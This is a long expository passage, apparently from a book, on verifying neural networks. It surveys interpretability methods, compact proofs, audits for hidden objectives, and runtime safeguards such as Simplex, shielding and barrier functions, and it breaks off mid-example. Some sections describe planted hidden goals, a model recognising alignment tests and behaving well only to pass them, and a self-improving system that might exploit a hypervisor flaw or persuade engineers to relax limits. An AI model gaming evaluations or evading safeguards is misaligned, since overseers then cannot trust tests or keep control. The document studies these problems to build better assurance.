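The proof about the brake network didn't depend on knowing what its two units were for. *Interpretability* research examines a network's internals to explain what the network and its parts compute. If it fully succeeded, engineers would know what each part does and could divide a safety requirement among the parts, as they do with a lift. The most ambitious branch, *mechanistic interpretability*, tries to use the weights to recover the algorithm that training produced.

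### Splitting activity into features

When a model processes an input, each neuron produces a number, its *activation*. An obvious first step is to find which inputs give a neuron a high activation. This sometimes worked well in image models. Amodei describes a car detector that combined signals from wheel detectors, active below the car, with other visual signals. But researchers at Anthropic found that most neurons in language models responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts.

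The cause seems to be *superposition*, which lets a network represent more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons and needs three concepts. It can represent the first concept with the pair of activations (1, 0), the second with (−0.5, 0.87) and the third with (−0.5, −0.87). To measure how strongly a concept is present, a later layer multiplies the activations by that concept's pair, number by number, and adds the results. When the activations are (1, 0), the first concept scores 1 and the others score −0.5, which a ReLU turns into 0. This works as long as the concepts rarely occur together. If the first two are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each of them scores only 0.5. The first neuron helps represent all three concepts, so anyone who studied it alone would find no single meaning.

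A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to undo the mixing. It converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, then rebuilds the activations from that list. Its training penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and discourages non-zero entries, so only a few entries are active at once. Each entry is a *feature*. Researchers, or another AI model, name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. In the two-neuron example, the ideal list would have three entries, and the activations (1, 0) would become (1, 0, 0).

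Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so these would be at most about 3% of the total. Activations rebuilt from these features also differ from the originals, and nobody can assume that the missing part is harmless. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, reports no sign of this error going away.

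### Linking features and testing the links

A *circuit* is a set of features, or smaller parts, and the connections through which they produce a behaviour. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin".

An *attribution graph* shows such a chain for one prompt. Each node is an active feature, and each arrow shows how much one feature contributed to another. In the simplest case, this contribution is the first feature's activation times the weight that connects the two. If "Texas" has an activation of 2 and its connection to "Austin" has a weight of 0.5, "Texas" contributes 1 to "Austin".

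Researchers have drawn these graphs for commercial models. But according to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), the method doesn't fully explain attention, the mechanism by which a transformer selects which earlier words to use. The general connections between features are also so noisy that researchers need a new graph for each prompt. Each graph therefore explains one answer, and researchers have to examine a sample of prompts to draw a conclusion about a whole class.

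The graph is a hypothesis until researchers test it by intervening on the network. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations. This showed that the feature affects the model's output, which researchers can't establish just by labelling the feature from the texts that activate it. Researchers can also *ablate* a part of the network, for example by freezing its activation at its average value, so that it carries no information about the current input. If the behaviour fails, the part was probably necessary. If the behaviour continues, the result is harder to interpret, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for the ablated one. Google DeepMind lists this *self-repair* among the obstacles to reverse-engineering.

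### A circuit followed from end to end

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train models that were less tangled from the start, instead of untangling them after training. They trained small language models on Python code, and after each training step they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero, so each neuron had few connections.

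They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron has a positive activation for any opening quotation mark. Another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal from there to the end of the text. A positive value makes the model output a double mark, and a negative value makes it output a single mark.

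To test the circuits, the researchers froze every node outside them at its average activation, and the models still did the tasks. When they froze only the nodes in the circuits, performance collapsed. This is strong evidence that the models use these circuits for these tasks, but a circuit's parts can have other uses. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. Some nodes also had additional meanings in other code.

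Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It measures nesting by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, then compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. In a text of 10 words and symbols, one open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the circuit can tell them apart. But in a text of 20 words and symbols, two open brackets give an average of only 0.1, so the model would probably mistake a nested list for a flat one.

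Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and found it in the complete model. Ordinary models of similar ability made it too. They also predicted that unmatched brackets in an earlier comment would make the model close a flat list twice, and it did. These predictions are better evidence of understanding than a plausible description, because they led the researchers to failures on inputs they hadn't yet tried.

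Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers expect that these models will probably never match the most capable ones. Each circuit took a researcher about a day, and the team had picked three that looked simple. On average across the tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

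Another use of sparse models, which might take less compute, is to train one alongside an existing ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In a first test, researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across the bridge. This made the ordinary model much more likely to output the other mark. A similar test with colons worked less well.

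A July 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examines single weights instead of circuits. It reports that people can individually explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models, far more than in ordinary models. This could eventually let researchers describe a model without first choosing a task. But the sparse models in the study are small, and sparse models still take extra compute to train.

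### Replacing the network with a program

If a simple program can do what the network does, developers can verify the program and use it instead. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) does this with *decision trees*, which choose an action through a series of simple comparisons, such as whether a ball is to the left of a certain point.

The VIPER algorithm trains a decision tree to imitate the network. It records the network's actions in many situations and fits a tree to them. Then it lets the tree play, records what the network would do in the new situations the tree reaches, and fits another tree to all the data. VIPER gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would do more harm. This keeps the trees small, because they don't need to copy actions that hardly matter.

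| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a pole upright on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Running with a simulated robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The scores in the first three rows are the highest possible. For the simplified version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues had an exact description of how the ball moves, so they could use a solver to search for starting positions from which the tree would lose. It found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. They added one comparison to the tree, ran the solver again, and proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses.

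The original network didn't make this mistake, though it may make others that nobody has found. The proof covers only the tree, so it gives no assurance about the network if developers keep using that instead. The trees for Pong also receive the ball's position and speed as numbers, so another component has to extract these from the screen. As with the guards on self-driving cars, the proof doesn't cover perception.

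A tree can be easy to verify but hard to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that VIPER's deep trees aren't interpretable, in the sense that a person couldn't work through the calculation. This matters less for safety if somebody has a specification for the solver to check. Without one, a person would have to read the tree to notice that something was wrong.

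*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method that tries to recover the network's own algorithm. It applies to recurrent networks, which process a list one item at a time and keep a *hidden state*, a set of numbers that serves as memory. MIPS searches for a very small network that does the task perfectly and rewrites its weights in a simpler equivalent form. It then checks whether the hidden states form separate clusters. If they do, MIPS can describe the network with a table showing how each input moves the hidden state from one cluster to another, and look for a short formula that produces the table.

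For binary addition, 10,000 hidden states fell into four clusters, which two bits are enough to label. One bit is the current digit of the answer, and the other is the carry. At each position, the extracted program adds the two digits and the carry, writes 1 if the total is odd, and carries 1 if the total is more than 1. To add 3 (011) and 1 (001), it starts on the right with 1 + 1, writes 0 and carries 1. The next total is also 2, so it does the same. The last total is 1, which gives 100, or 4. Michaud and colleagues proved with a program verifier that this method adds any two binary numbers correctly, including those outside the test set.

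MIPS produced a fully accurate program for 32 of 62 tasks. The researchers had already discarded tasks that the networks couldn't learn perfectly, and the largest hidden state had only 81 numbers. In some failures, the clusters were too noisy. In others, such as finding the most common digit so far, the network stored a continuous quantity and had no clusters.

Both methods work best when a short program for the task exists. Nobody knows of one that recognises a person in a picture, so a program extracted from the lift's camera network might be inaccurate or nearly as hard to understand as the network. The same is probably true of a program extracted from a language model.

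### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

A good explanation of a network should make it easier to prove things about the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this idea to measure the quality of explanations. They trained 151 small transformers, from different random starting points, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. For each model, they wanted to prove a lower bound on its accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs.

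Someone who knows nothing about how a model works can run it on every input. This gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations.

The researchers found that one model's only attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one lower, and about 12 times as much as a number two lower, then copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Because the head computes a weighted average, the researchers also showed that the model is right on an input whenever it is right on certain simpler versions with at most three different numbers. A proof that checks only these simpler inputs takes about 2²⁵ operations, some four million times fewer than checking every input, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average.

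Even shorter proofs used more of the explanation and gave weaker guarantees. One with about 2²¹ operations guaranteed 70.2% accuracy. Without a trick for combining two sources of error, the guarantee fell to 34.9%, and some proofs of similar length guaranteed almost nothing. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for models that fitted the simplified explanation more closely, so it tests the explanation as well as the model.

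Gross and colleagues also counted how many numbers would still be needed to describe a model's behaviour if the explanation were correct. The count was about 2³⁰ when they checked every input, 2¹⁴ for the proof with simpler inputs, and 2¹² or 2¹³ for the shortest proofs. So a person might overlook that an explanation is incomplete, either because it leaves much of the behaviour to be checked case by case or because it is too inaccurate to support a useful bound.

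The main obstacle is noise, meaning the small terms that every explanation leaves out. A proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of them. If 10,000 such terms are each plus or minus 0.01 at random, their sum is typically about 1 in magnitude, but a proof based only on their sizes has to allow for 100. When the researchers simplified several of a model's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. As with a verifier's bounds, the problem gets worse with every layer.

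### Searching for a hidden objective

Proofs need a stated property, but an auditor may have to find a fault that nobody has described. In an exercise at Anthropic that Amodei described in 2025, a "red team" introduced a fault into a model and several "blue teams" tried to find it. Amodei reports that multiple blue teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Google DeepMind describes an exercise of this kind in which researchers used further training to give a model a hidden goal that the investigators didn't know. It counts the extraction of a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders, which require access to a model's activations.

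Methods that need only the model's text can be effective too. In *prefilling*, for example, the investigator writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue. According to a comment on Neel Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), such methods are very powerful in experiments with planted faults but may work less well on commercial models. Companies put much more effort into making those models' output look friendly, so the text could reveal less about what happens inside.

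Unlike real auditors, the blue teams also had the advantage of knowing there was something to find. A team that finds nothing in a new model can't tell whether the model is sound or the search missed a fault. The exercise is a useful measure of how well people can find one kind of planted fault, but it doesn't show how much to trust a search that finds nothing.

### How much assurance to expect

Amodei hopes that interpretability will become something like a brain scan that is highly likely to reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. In 2025, Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The argument for looking inside a model is that a deceptive one can produce whatever text its evaluators want. Amodei compares testing such a model to asking people whether they are terrorists.

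Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, once held a similar view but now thinks it applies a double standard. Behavioural tests are unreliable, but explanations of a model's internals also have deep problems, including superposition and errors in the best available tools. Nanda doubts that either approach can provide highly reliable safeguards against an AI far more capable than people. As a rough standard for "highly reliable", Nanda suggests a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is numerically no stricter than the level Bloomfield and Rushby call weak assurance.

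Finding a circuit for deception would be evidence of a problem, but showing that a model has none is especially hard, because researchers may have missed it. One reader of Nanda's essay suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, where the deception might be. Another reader replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that they cover. The proposal resembles replacing a network with an extracted program, and has the same difficulty, since no one has extracted such a program from a large language model.

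Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, is more critical. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, he and Hiscott (2025) argue that years of effort have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because the field rests on a flawed assumption. One assumption that could be wrong is that capable models contain simple mechanisms for people to find. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that such models may do complex tasks in ways that cannot be described simply. But the claim that the field has provided no insight goes too far, given the bracket experiment and the blue teams' results.

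Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from complete reverse-engineering in 2025, partly because progress had been disappointing. For example, it had expected classifiers built from sparse autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary ones, and they mostly didn't. The team now judges its methods by whether they help with specific safety problems, and tries simple methods first. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, apparently by Hendrycks, calls the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

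The team's main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts to find a *steering vector*, a direction in the activations that roughly corresponds to awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this vector during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

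This is an improvement on behavioural testing. Santos-Grueiro's theorem concerns an evaluator who sees only what a system does, whereas these researchers got new information by changing the system's internal state. They didn't need to understand the whole model, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple vector. But subtracting a vector can have side effects, so some of the additional misbehaviour may have had causes other than reduced awareness of the test. The method also only partly corrected the problem, so 8% isn't necessarily the rate in real use.

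Leo Gao defends the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, citing progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits, including the sparse models. Gao argues that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. Google DeepMind doesn't rule out full understanding with enough time and investment, so the two disagree largely about where researchers should put their effort now.

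Nanda's position on high assurance has the best support. Researchers have repeatedly found problems by examining a model's internals, but no one has used those internals to show that a large language model is free of a given problem. Explaining individual weights in small sparse models is far short of the check-up that Amodei wants, and Anthropic's target year is about to begin.

### Explaining the successor

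The more similar two models are, the more an explanation of one can help with the other. Gross and colleagues studied one of their 151 transformers closely, then confirmed that the others worked in the same way. The mathematical argument in their proofs holds for any model with that architecture, so developers only have to repeat the calculation when the weights change. If an update makes the model work differently, the bound from the old explanation is still valid but low. This is useful for a system that changes itself, because developers would see the guarantee weaken and could reject the update or look for a new explanation.

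However, those models shared an architecture and a task, whereas a new language model may differ from its predecessor in size, data and abilities. A sparse autoencoder describes the activations of a particular model, so researchers may have to train a new one and name its features again. Some findings may carry over, as the mistake with long lists did from sparse models to ordinary ones, but researchers have to confirm this for each new model. Proofs about small programs such as the repaired Pong tree remain valid as long as developers leave the programs unchanged, but that also prevents the programs from improving.

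People can't do all this work by hand. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits. If each circuit took a day to study, a million would take one researcher 4,000 years at 250 working days a year. AI systems already name features, and Google DeepMind says agents can now carry out some investigations for its researchers. Nanda thinks large numbers of AI systems doing research could be an exception to the pessimistic forecast, because they could make unexpected breakthroughs or inspect every feature in detail.

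Using one AI to explain another may only move the trust problem to the explaining AI, depending on what people do with its explanations. A model that describes another model's activations in words may describe them wrongly. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* includes the objection that the describing model can hallucinate the thoughts that people want to monitor. The explaining AI might also have the same blind spots as the successor it examines, or its training might make it overlook certain faults. People can test its explanations by using them to predict the effects of interventions, but only in a sample of cases.

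Compact proofs need much less trust. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents them as a way to assess explanations of a model's mechanism obtained by any other method. An AI could supply these explanations too. If an explanation is mistaken, the resulting bound may be useless, but it is still correct. People have to trust the mathematical argument and the program that does the calculation, but not the source of the explanation.

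Even so, a bound on average accuracy is a weak safety guarantee. The 95.3% bound for the small transformers still allows errors on nearly 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and a single input is enough to trigger a backdoor. The same method could in principle prove stricter properties, but somebody would first have to state them. Nobody yet has explanations of large language models accurate enough to give a useful bound, either on average accuracy or on stricter properties. If an AI described its successor's design, people would therefore have to test the description or take it on trust, because it would come without a useful proof.

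## Pairing a learned controller with a verified safeguard

Engineers can also leave a trained network opaque and pair it with a *safeguard*, a small, verified component that can block or replace the network's actions while the system runs. If the safeguard can keep the system safe whatever the network does, nobody has to explain the network's weights.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives sorting a list as a simple example. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't verify a fast one. They can still use the fast program if it can only rearrange the items, not add, change or delete them. A checker goes through the result once to confirm that the items are in order. If they aren't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final result is always correct.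 Sha notes that the proof covers "all possible new sorting components", including a person sorting by hand.

### The Simplex architecture

A program can check a sorted list before anyone uses it, but often nobody can tell whether a steering command is right. Sha's solution is to carry out the command anyway, provided that a simpler controller could still recover from the resulting state. This design, the *Simplex architecture*, has a complex controller that performs well but has no guarantee, a simple verified controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal control software is new and complex, while its secondary software uses control laws developed for the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary software can handle.

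Simplex began as a way to make upgrades safe. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted to let factories install new software without stopping work. The usual protection was to run several copies of a program and follow the majority, but this doesn't help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the upgrade has no effect, and if they upgrade the majority, a bug can bring down the system. In a demonstration of Simplex, a computer balanced an upright pole while members of the audience rewrote its control program and put in any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues report that the changes could improve the control but not make it worse.

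In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) repeated the pole experiment with a neural network as the complex controller. They first estimated the region of states from which the simple controller can bring the pole back upright. A formula gives each state an index, which is 0 when the pole is balanced and 1 at the edge of the region. If the index reaches 1, the simple controller takes over until the index falls below 0.1. The gap between these two thresholds prevents rapid switching. When somebody pushed the pole hard, the network drove it towards instability and the simple controller stabilised it.

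### A car that cannot hit the wall

Suppose a learned controller drives a car towards a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, and the brakes can slow the car by 8 m/s every second. The stopping distance is *v*²/(2 × 8) = 400/16 = 25 m. Ten times a second, the controller proposes an acceleration and the safeguard calculates what the car's speed and gap to the obstacle would be a tenth of a second later. The safeguard allows the acceleration only if the new gap would exceed the stopping distance at the new speed. Otherwise it brakes fully.

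If the gap is 30 m and the controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², the car would travel 2.01 m and reach 20.2 m/s. The remaining gap of 27.99 m would exceed the stopping distance of 25.50 m, so the safeguard allows the acceleration. If the gap is 27 m, the same action would leave only 24.99 m, which is less than the stopping distance, so the safeguard brakes. The car then travels 1.96 m and slows to 19.2 m/s, which leaves a gap of 25.04 m and a stopping distance of 23.04 m.

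We can prove by induction that the car never hits the obstacle. Suppose the gap exceeds the stopping distance at the start of an interval.

- If the safeguard allows the controller's action, the gap still exceeds the stopping distance at the end, because that is what the safeguard checked.
- If the safeguard brakes, the gap and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount (1.96 m in the example), so the gap is still the larger of the two.

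If the condition holds when the drive starts, it therefore holds at the end of every interval. The stopping distance is never negative, so the gap is more than zero at each of those points. The car only moves forwards, so the gap is smallest at the end of an interval, and the car can't hit the obstacle partway through either.

The proof would hold even if the controller proposed random numbers, but the safeguard has to predict one interval ahead. At 20 m/s with a gap of 26 m, the car can still stop. If it holds its speed for one more interval, the gap falls to 24 m, and even with full braking it hits the obstacle at 4 m/s. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee for their pole requires the same kind of prediction. They left it out because computing time was short and their estimated region was cautious. They never saw the omission cause a failure, but without the prediction they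 have a good test record for the pole rather than a proof.

### Shielding a learning agent

For the car, one formula shows how early to brake. *Shielding* computes the equivalent automatically for systems that engineers can describe with a finite number of states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied it to reinforcement-learning agents. Engineers supply a safety rule and a rough model of what the environment can do. An algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the environment makes the worst moves the model permits. It finds every state from which the agent could stay safe forever, and the shield allows only actions that are sure to lead to one of those states.

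One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre flows out each second whether the valve is open or closed. The valve has to stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The shield doesn't let the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could raise the level from 94 litres to 100. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, since up to 3 could drain after the valve closes. The game used to compute the shield has 602 states, and the computation took less than a second.

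A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the action the agent chooses and replace it if it is unsafe. In the experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones and often learned faster. A simulated car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed.

However, an agent that trains behind a shield may come to depend on it. If the agent proposes an unsafe action and receives the reward for the safe replacement, it has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. Penalties discourage such proposals but don't guarantee that they stop, so Alshiekh and colleagues say that the shield must stay in place after training. *CBF-RL* (2025) also uses penalties so that the agent learns to need fewer corrections.

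*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model automatically from a simulated grid world. The tool can do this because the simulation's code already defines everything that can happen in the grid world, but no program does that for a real road.

### Barrier functions

A car's speed and position vary continuously, so engineers often use a *barrier function* instead of a list of states. This is a function *B* that assigns a number to each state and meets two requirements. *B* is non-negative only on safe states. And from any state where *B* is non-negative, at least one available action satisfies

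*B*(next state) ≥ (1 − *c*) × *B*(current state),

where *c* is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The safeguard allows only actions that satisfy this condition. After *n* steps, *B* is at least (1 − *c*)ⁿ times its starting value. If it starts at zero or above, it therefore never becomes negative, and the system never leaves the safe states.

For the car, *B* can be the gap minus the stopping distance. At 20 m/s with a gap of 30 m, *B* is 5. Accelerating at 2 m/s² would lower *B* to 2.49, which the simple braking rule allows. But with *c* = 0.2, *B* must stay at 4 or above, so the safeguard rejects the action. Full braking would keep *B* at 5, but braking at 4 m/s² is enough because it leaves *B* at 4.01. A safeguard of this kind usually picks the allowed action closest to the one proposed, so a small *c* makes the car slow down earlier and more gently.

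The gap alone would not work as a barrier. A car 5 m from a wall and travelling towards it at 20 m/s still has a positive gap, but no action can prevent a crash. The hard part is finding a function that excludes such states, and for a drone flying among obstacles there may be no textbook formula.

### Training a network to find the barrier

Researchers can train a neural network to serve as *B* and have a separate program check it. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The network learns from a sample of states, and a solver then searches the whole state space for any state that violates the requirements. If the solver finds one, the network trains on it and the solver searches again. If the solver shows that no such state exists, *B* is a valid *certificate*, an object that takes little computation to check and whose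 validity implies a property.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British government research programme, Ammann proposes having AI do the difficult search for certificates while the checker "stays small and trusted". Checking takes less computation than searching, but it can still take a lot. According to *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), most methods rely on solvers that scale poorly to deep networks. The proof also covers only the model of the system, which in the *k*-inductive method comes from data recorded on a single run.

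A system that changes itself can invalidate some kinds of certificate but not others. Some certificates show that one particular learned controller keeps *B* non-negative. The proof depends on the controller's weights, so retraining invalidates it, as it does for the proofs about aircraft networks. Other certificates show only that a safe action always exists, and a safeguard makes sure that the system takes one. These remain valid when the controller changes.

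### Results in simulation and on robots

Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, tested a learned barrier on a simulated small racing car with tyres that lose grip and a motor that responds late. They trained one network to predict the car's motion and others to act as barriers. During training, a state counted as safe only if at least one of 22 emergency manoeuvres would avoid a crash. This requirement made a difference mainly at higher speeds. In 2.6% of the states where the car was clear of an obstacle, none of the manoeuvres would have avoided a crash, and above 4 m/s the figure was 4.4%.

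The car then drove through 200 cluttered layouts not used for tuning. The researchers compared an ordinary planner on its own, with the learned barrier, and with a hand-written barrier based on a simpler model of the car.

| Target speed | Controller | Finished | Crashed or left the track | Stalled or ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m/s | Planner alone | 172 | 1 | 27 |
| 3.5 m/s | With learned barrier | 166 | 0 | 34 |
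| 3.5 m/s | With hand-written barrier | 122 | 58 | 20 |
| 4.0 m/s | Planner alone | 168 | 12 | 20 |
| 4.0 m/s | With learned barrier | 169 | 0 | 31 |
| 4.0 m/s | With hand-written barrier | 55 | 70 | 75 |

At 4.0 m/s, the learned barrier eliminated all 12 unsafe runs with no fewer finishes, though the car stalled more often. At 3.5 m/s, it prevented one unsafe run but reduced the number of finishes by six. The hand-written barrier was much worse than no safeguard, because the simulated car didn't move the way the barrier's equations assumed.

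The learned barrier, however, is not a verified safeguard. The obstacle network initially rated 1.7% of unsafe states in a separate set as safe, so Vamsi and colleagues added a margin large enough to remove these errors from that set. By the rule of three, 200 safe runs give an upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate. At 6 m/s the front tyres lose their grip, and the safeguard steers the car into the wall.

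The loss in performance from a safeguard varies widely between tasks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) found no loss on a standard task with a pole on a cart, where the shielded agent earned the full score of 200. On a second version of the task, the shielded agent was always safe but scored only 31. An agent trained to avoid danger through penalties scored 171, with a safety probability of 81%. The loss depends heavily on how good the fallback controller is and how many states the engineers can prove safe.

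Tests on real robots are encouraging but small. In *ORN-CBF* (2025), a ground robot with a learned barrier succeeded in every trial, while the best planner without one succeeded in 70%. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports the same kind of test with ten layouts, in which *B* sometimes fell slightly below zero. No guarantee applied at those moments, but the robot had an extra margin around obstacles and didn't collide. Nesti and colleagues threw a cardboard box in front of a rover, and its safeguard triggered a stop within a tenth of a second.

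### When a safeguard outlasts self-modification

The proof for the car does not depend on the controller's weights. Developers could retrain the controller, replace it or let it rewrite itself every night, and the proof would still apply as long as the safeguard stays the same, its physical model stays accurate and it keeps final control over the brakes. This is a major advantage over proofs about a network's weights.

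Maintaining these conditions takes additional engineering. Sha requires that faults in the complex part can't corrupt the simple one, and that the simple one always runs in time. On the rover, Nesti and colleagues used a *hypervisor*, a program that divides one computer into isolated parts. The neural network ran in a part connected to the internet, and only the other part could access the motors. The researchers then simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The safeguard limited the speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course.

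That attack changed only the network's output. A self-improving system that writes software might instead exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or persuade an engineer to relax a limit. The proof covers neither case, because the safeguard would have been changed or would no longer be in control.

Better performance can also make errors in the physical model matter more. A controller rewarded for speed will tend to drive closer to the safeguard's limit, where a small error in the assumed braking power can cause a crash. The real risk may therefore rise even though the proof is unchanged.

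A fixed safeguard also limits what self-improvement can achieve. If the car gets better brakes, the safeguard still uses a model of the old ones and slows the car earlier than necessary. Engineers have to update the model and prove the new safeguard correct before the car can benefit from the new brakes.

### How safeguards fail

A safeguard can receive wrong information. If the distance sensor shows 25 m when the true gap is 23 m, a car at 20 m/s that starts braking then will hit the obstacle at nearly 6 m/s. Engineers can subtract the largest expected error from every reading, but this doesn't help if the sensor misses the obstacle entirely. The rover's safeguard used only laser distance measurements, which can be interpreted without a trained network. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) instead extends the Simplex idea to perception. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving a driverless shuttle bus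 its own track so that it doesn't need to recognise other road users.

The physical model can leave out a hazard. On a wet road where braking slows the car by only 6 m/s², the car needs 33 m to stop from 20 m/s. If the safeguard starts braking only when the gap is 25 m, the car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports a similar problem with a four-legged robot on a slippery, slanted ramp. The robot repeatedly left the safe area both with no safeguard and with one that ignored slipping. A safeguard that allowed for slips measured on the course succeeded in four of five runs. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that damage can also make a model wrong after engineers have checked it.

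A rule about stationary obstacles also leaves out other kinds of accident. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at junctions.

Finally, there may be no safe action left. If a child steps out 15 m in front of a car travelling at 20 m/s, the gap is already shorter than the stopping distance, so the induction can't start. To prevent this, the safeguard would have to keep the car below about 15 m/s wherever a child might appear. In the racing simulator, the safeguard relaxes the barrier condition when no action satisfies it, so it always gives a command, but the command may be unsafe.

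Stopping isn't always a safe fallback either. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a car that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that keeps going. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) describes a robot that chooses between several fallback controllers depending on its situation. Each controller still needs its own proof that it can recover. For an AI agent that runs a company's computers, engineers would first have to work out what a safe fallback is, since shutting everything down could do serious harm.

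## Guaranteed safe AI: world model, specification and verifier

The car's safeguard needed only a formula for braking and a rule about distance. An AI that runs an electricity grid or designs medicines can do harm in many more ways. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework for extending this kind of assurance to such systems. Its authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark.

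In this framework, an AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that depends on three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions change its environment. The *safety specification* defines which of those changes are acceptable. The *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Nobody has to understand the AI's internal design. In one version, called a *gatekeeper*, the AI's proposals take effect only after they pass the verifier.

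The world model lets a proof say something about consequences, which the proofs about the aircraft networks didn't cover.

### One plan for a power grid

Suppose an AI plans a small grid's electricity supply for each half-hour. For the next one, it proposes switching off a gas plant because wind power is cheaper. Engineers have given the gatekeeper this world model:

- The other power stations supply 900 megawatts (MW), but one 150 MW generator has a 1 in 2,000 chance of failing during the half-hour.
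- Wind farms supply at least 120 MW, except with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000.
- A battery can supply another 100 MW. The battery and the gas plant always work.
- Demand is somewhere between 950 and 1,000 MW.

The specification allows a shortage with a probability of at most 2 in 10,000.

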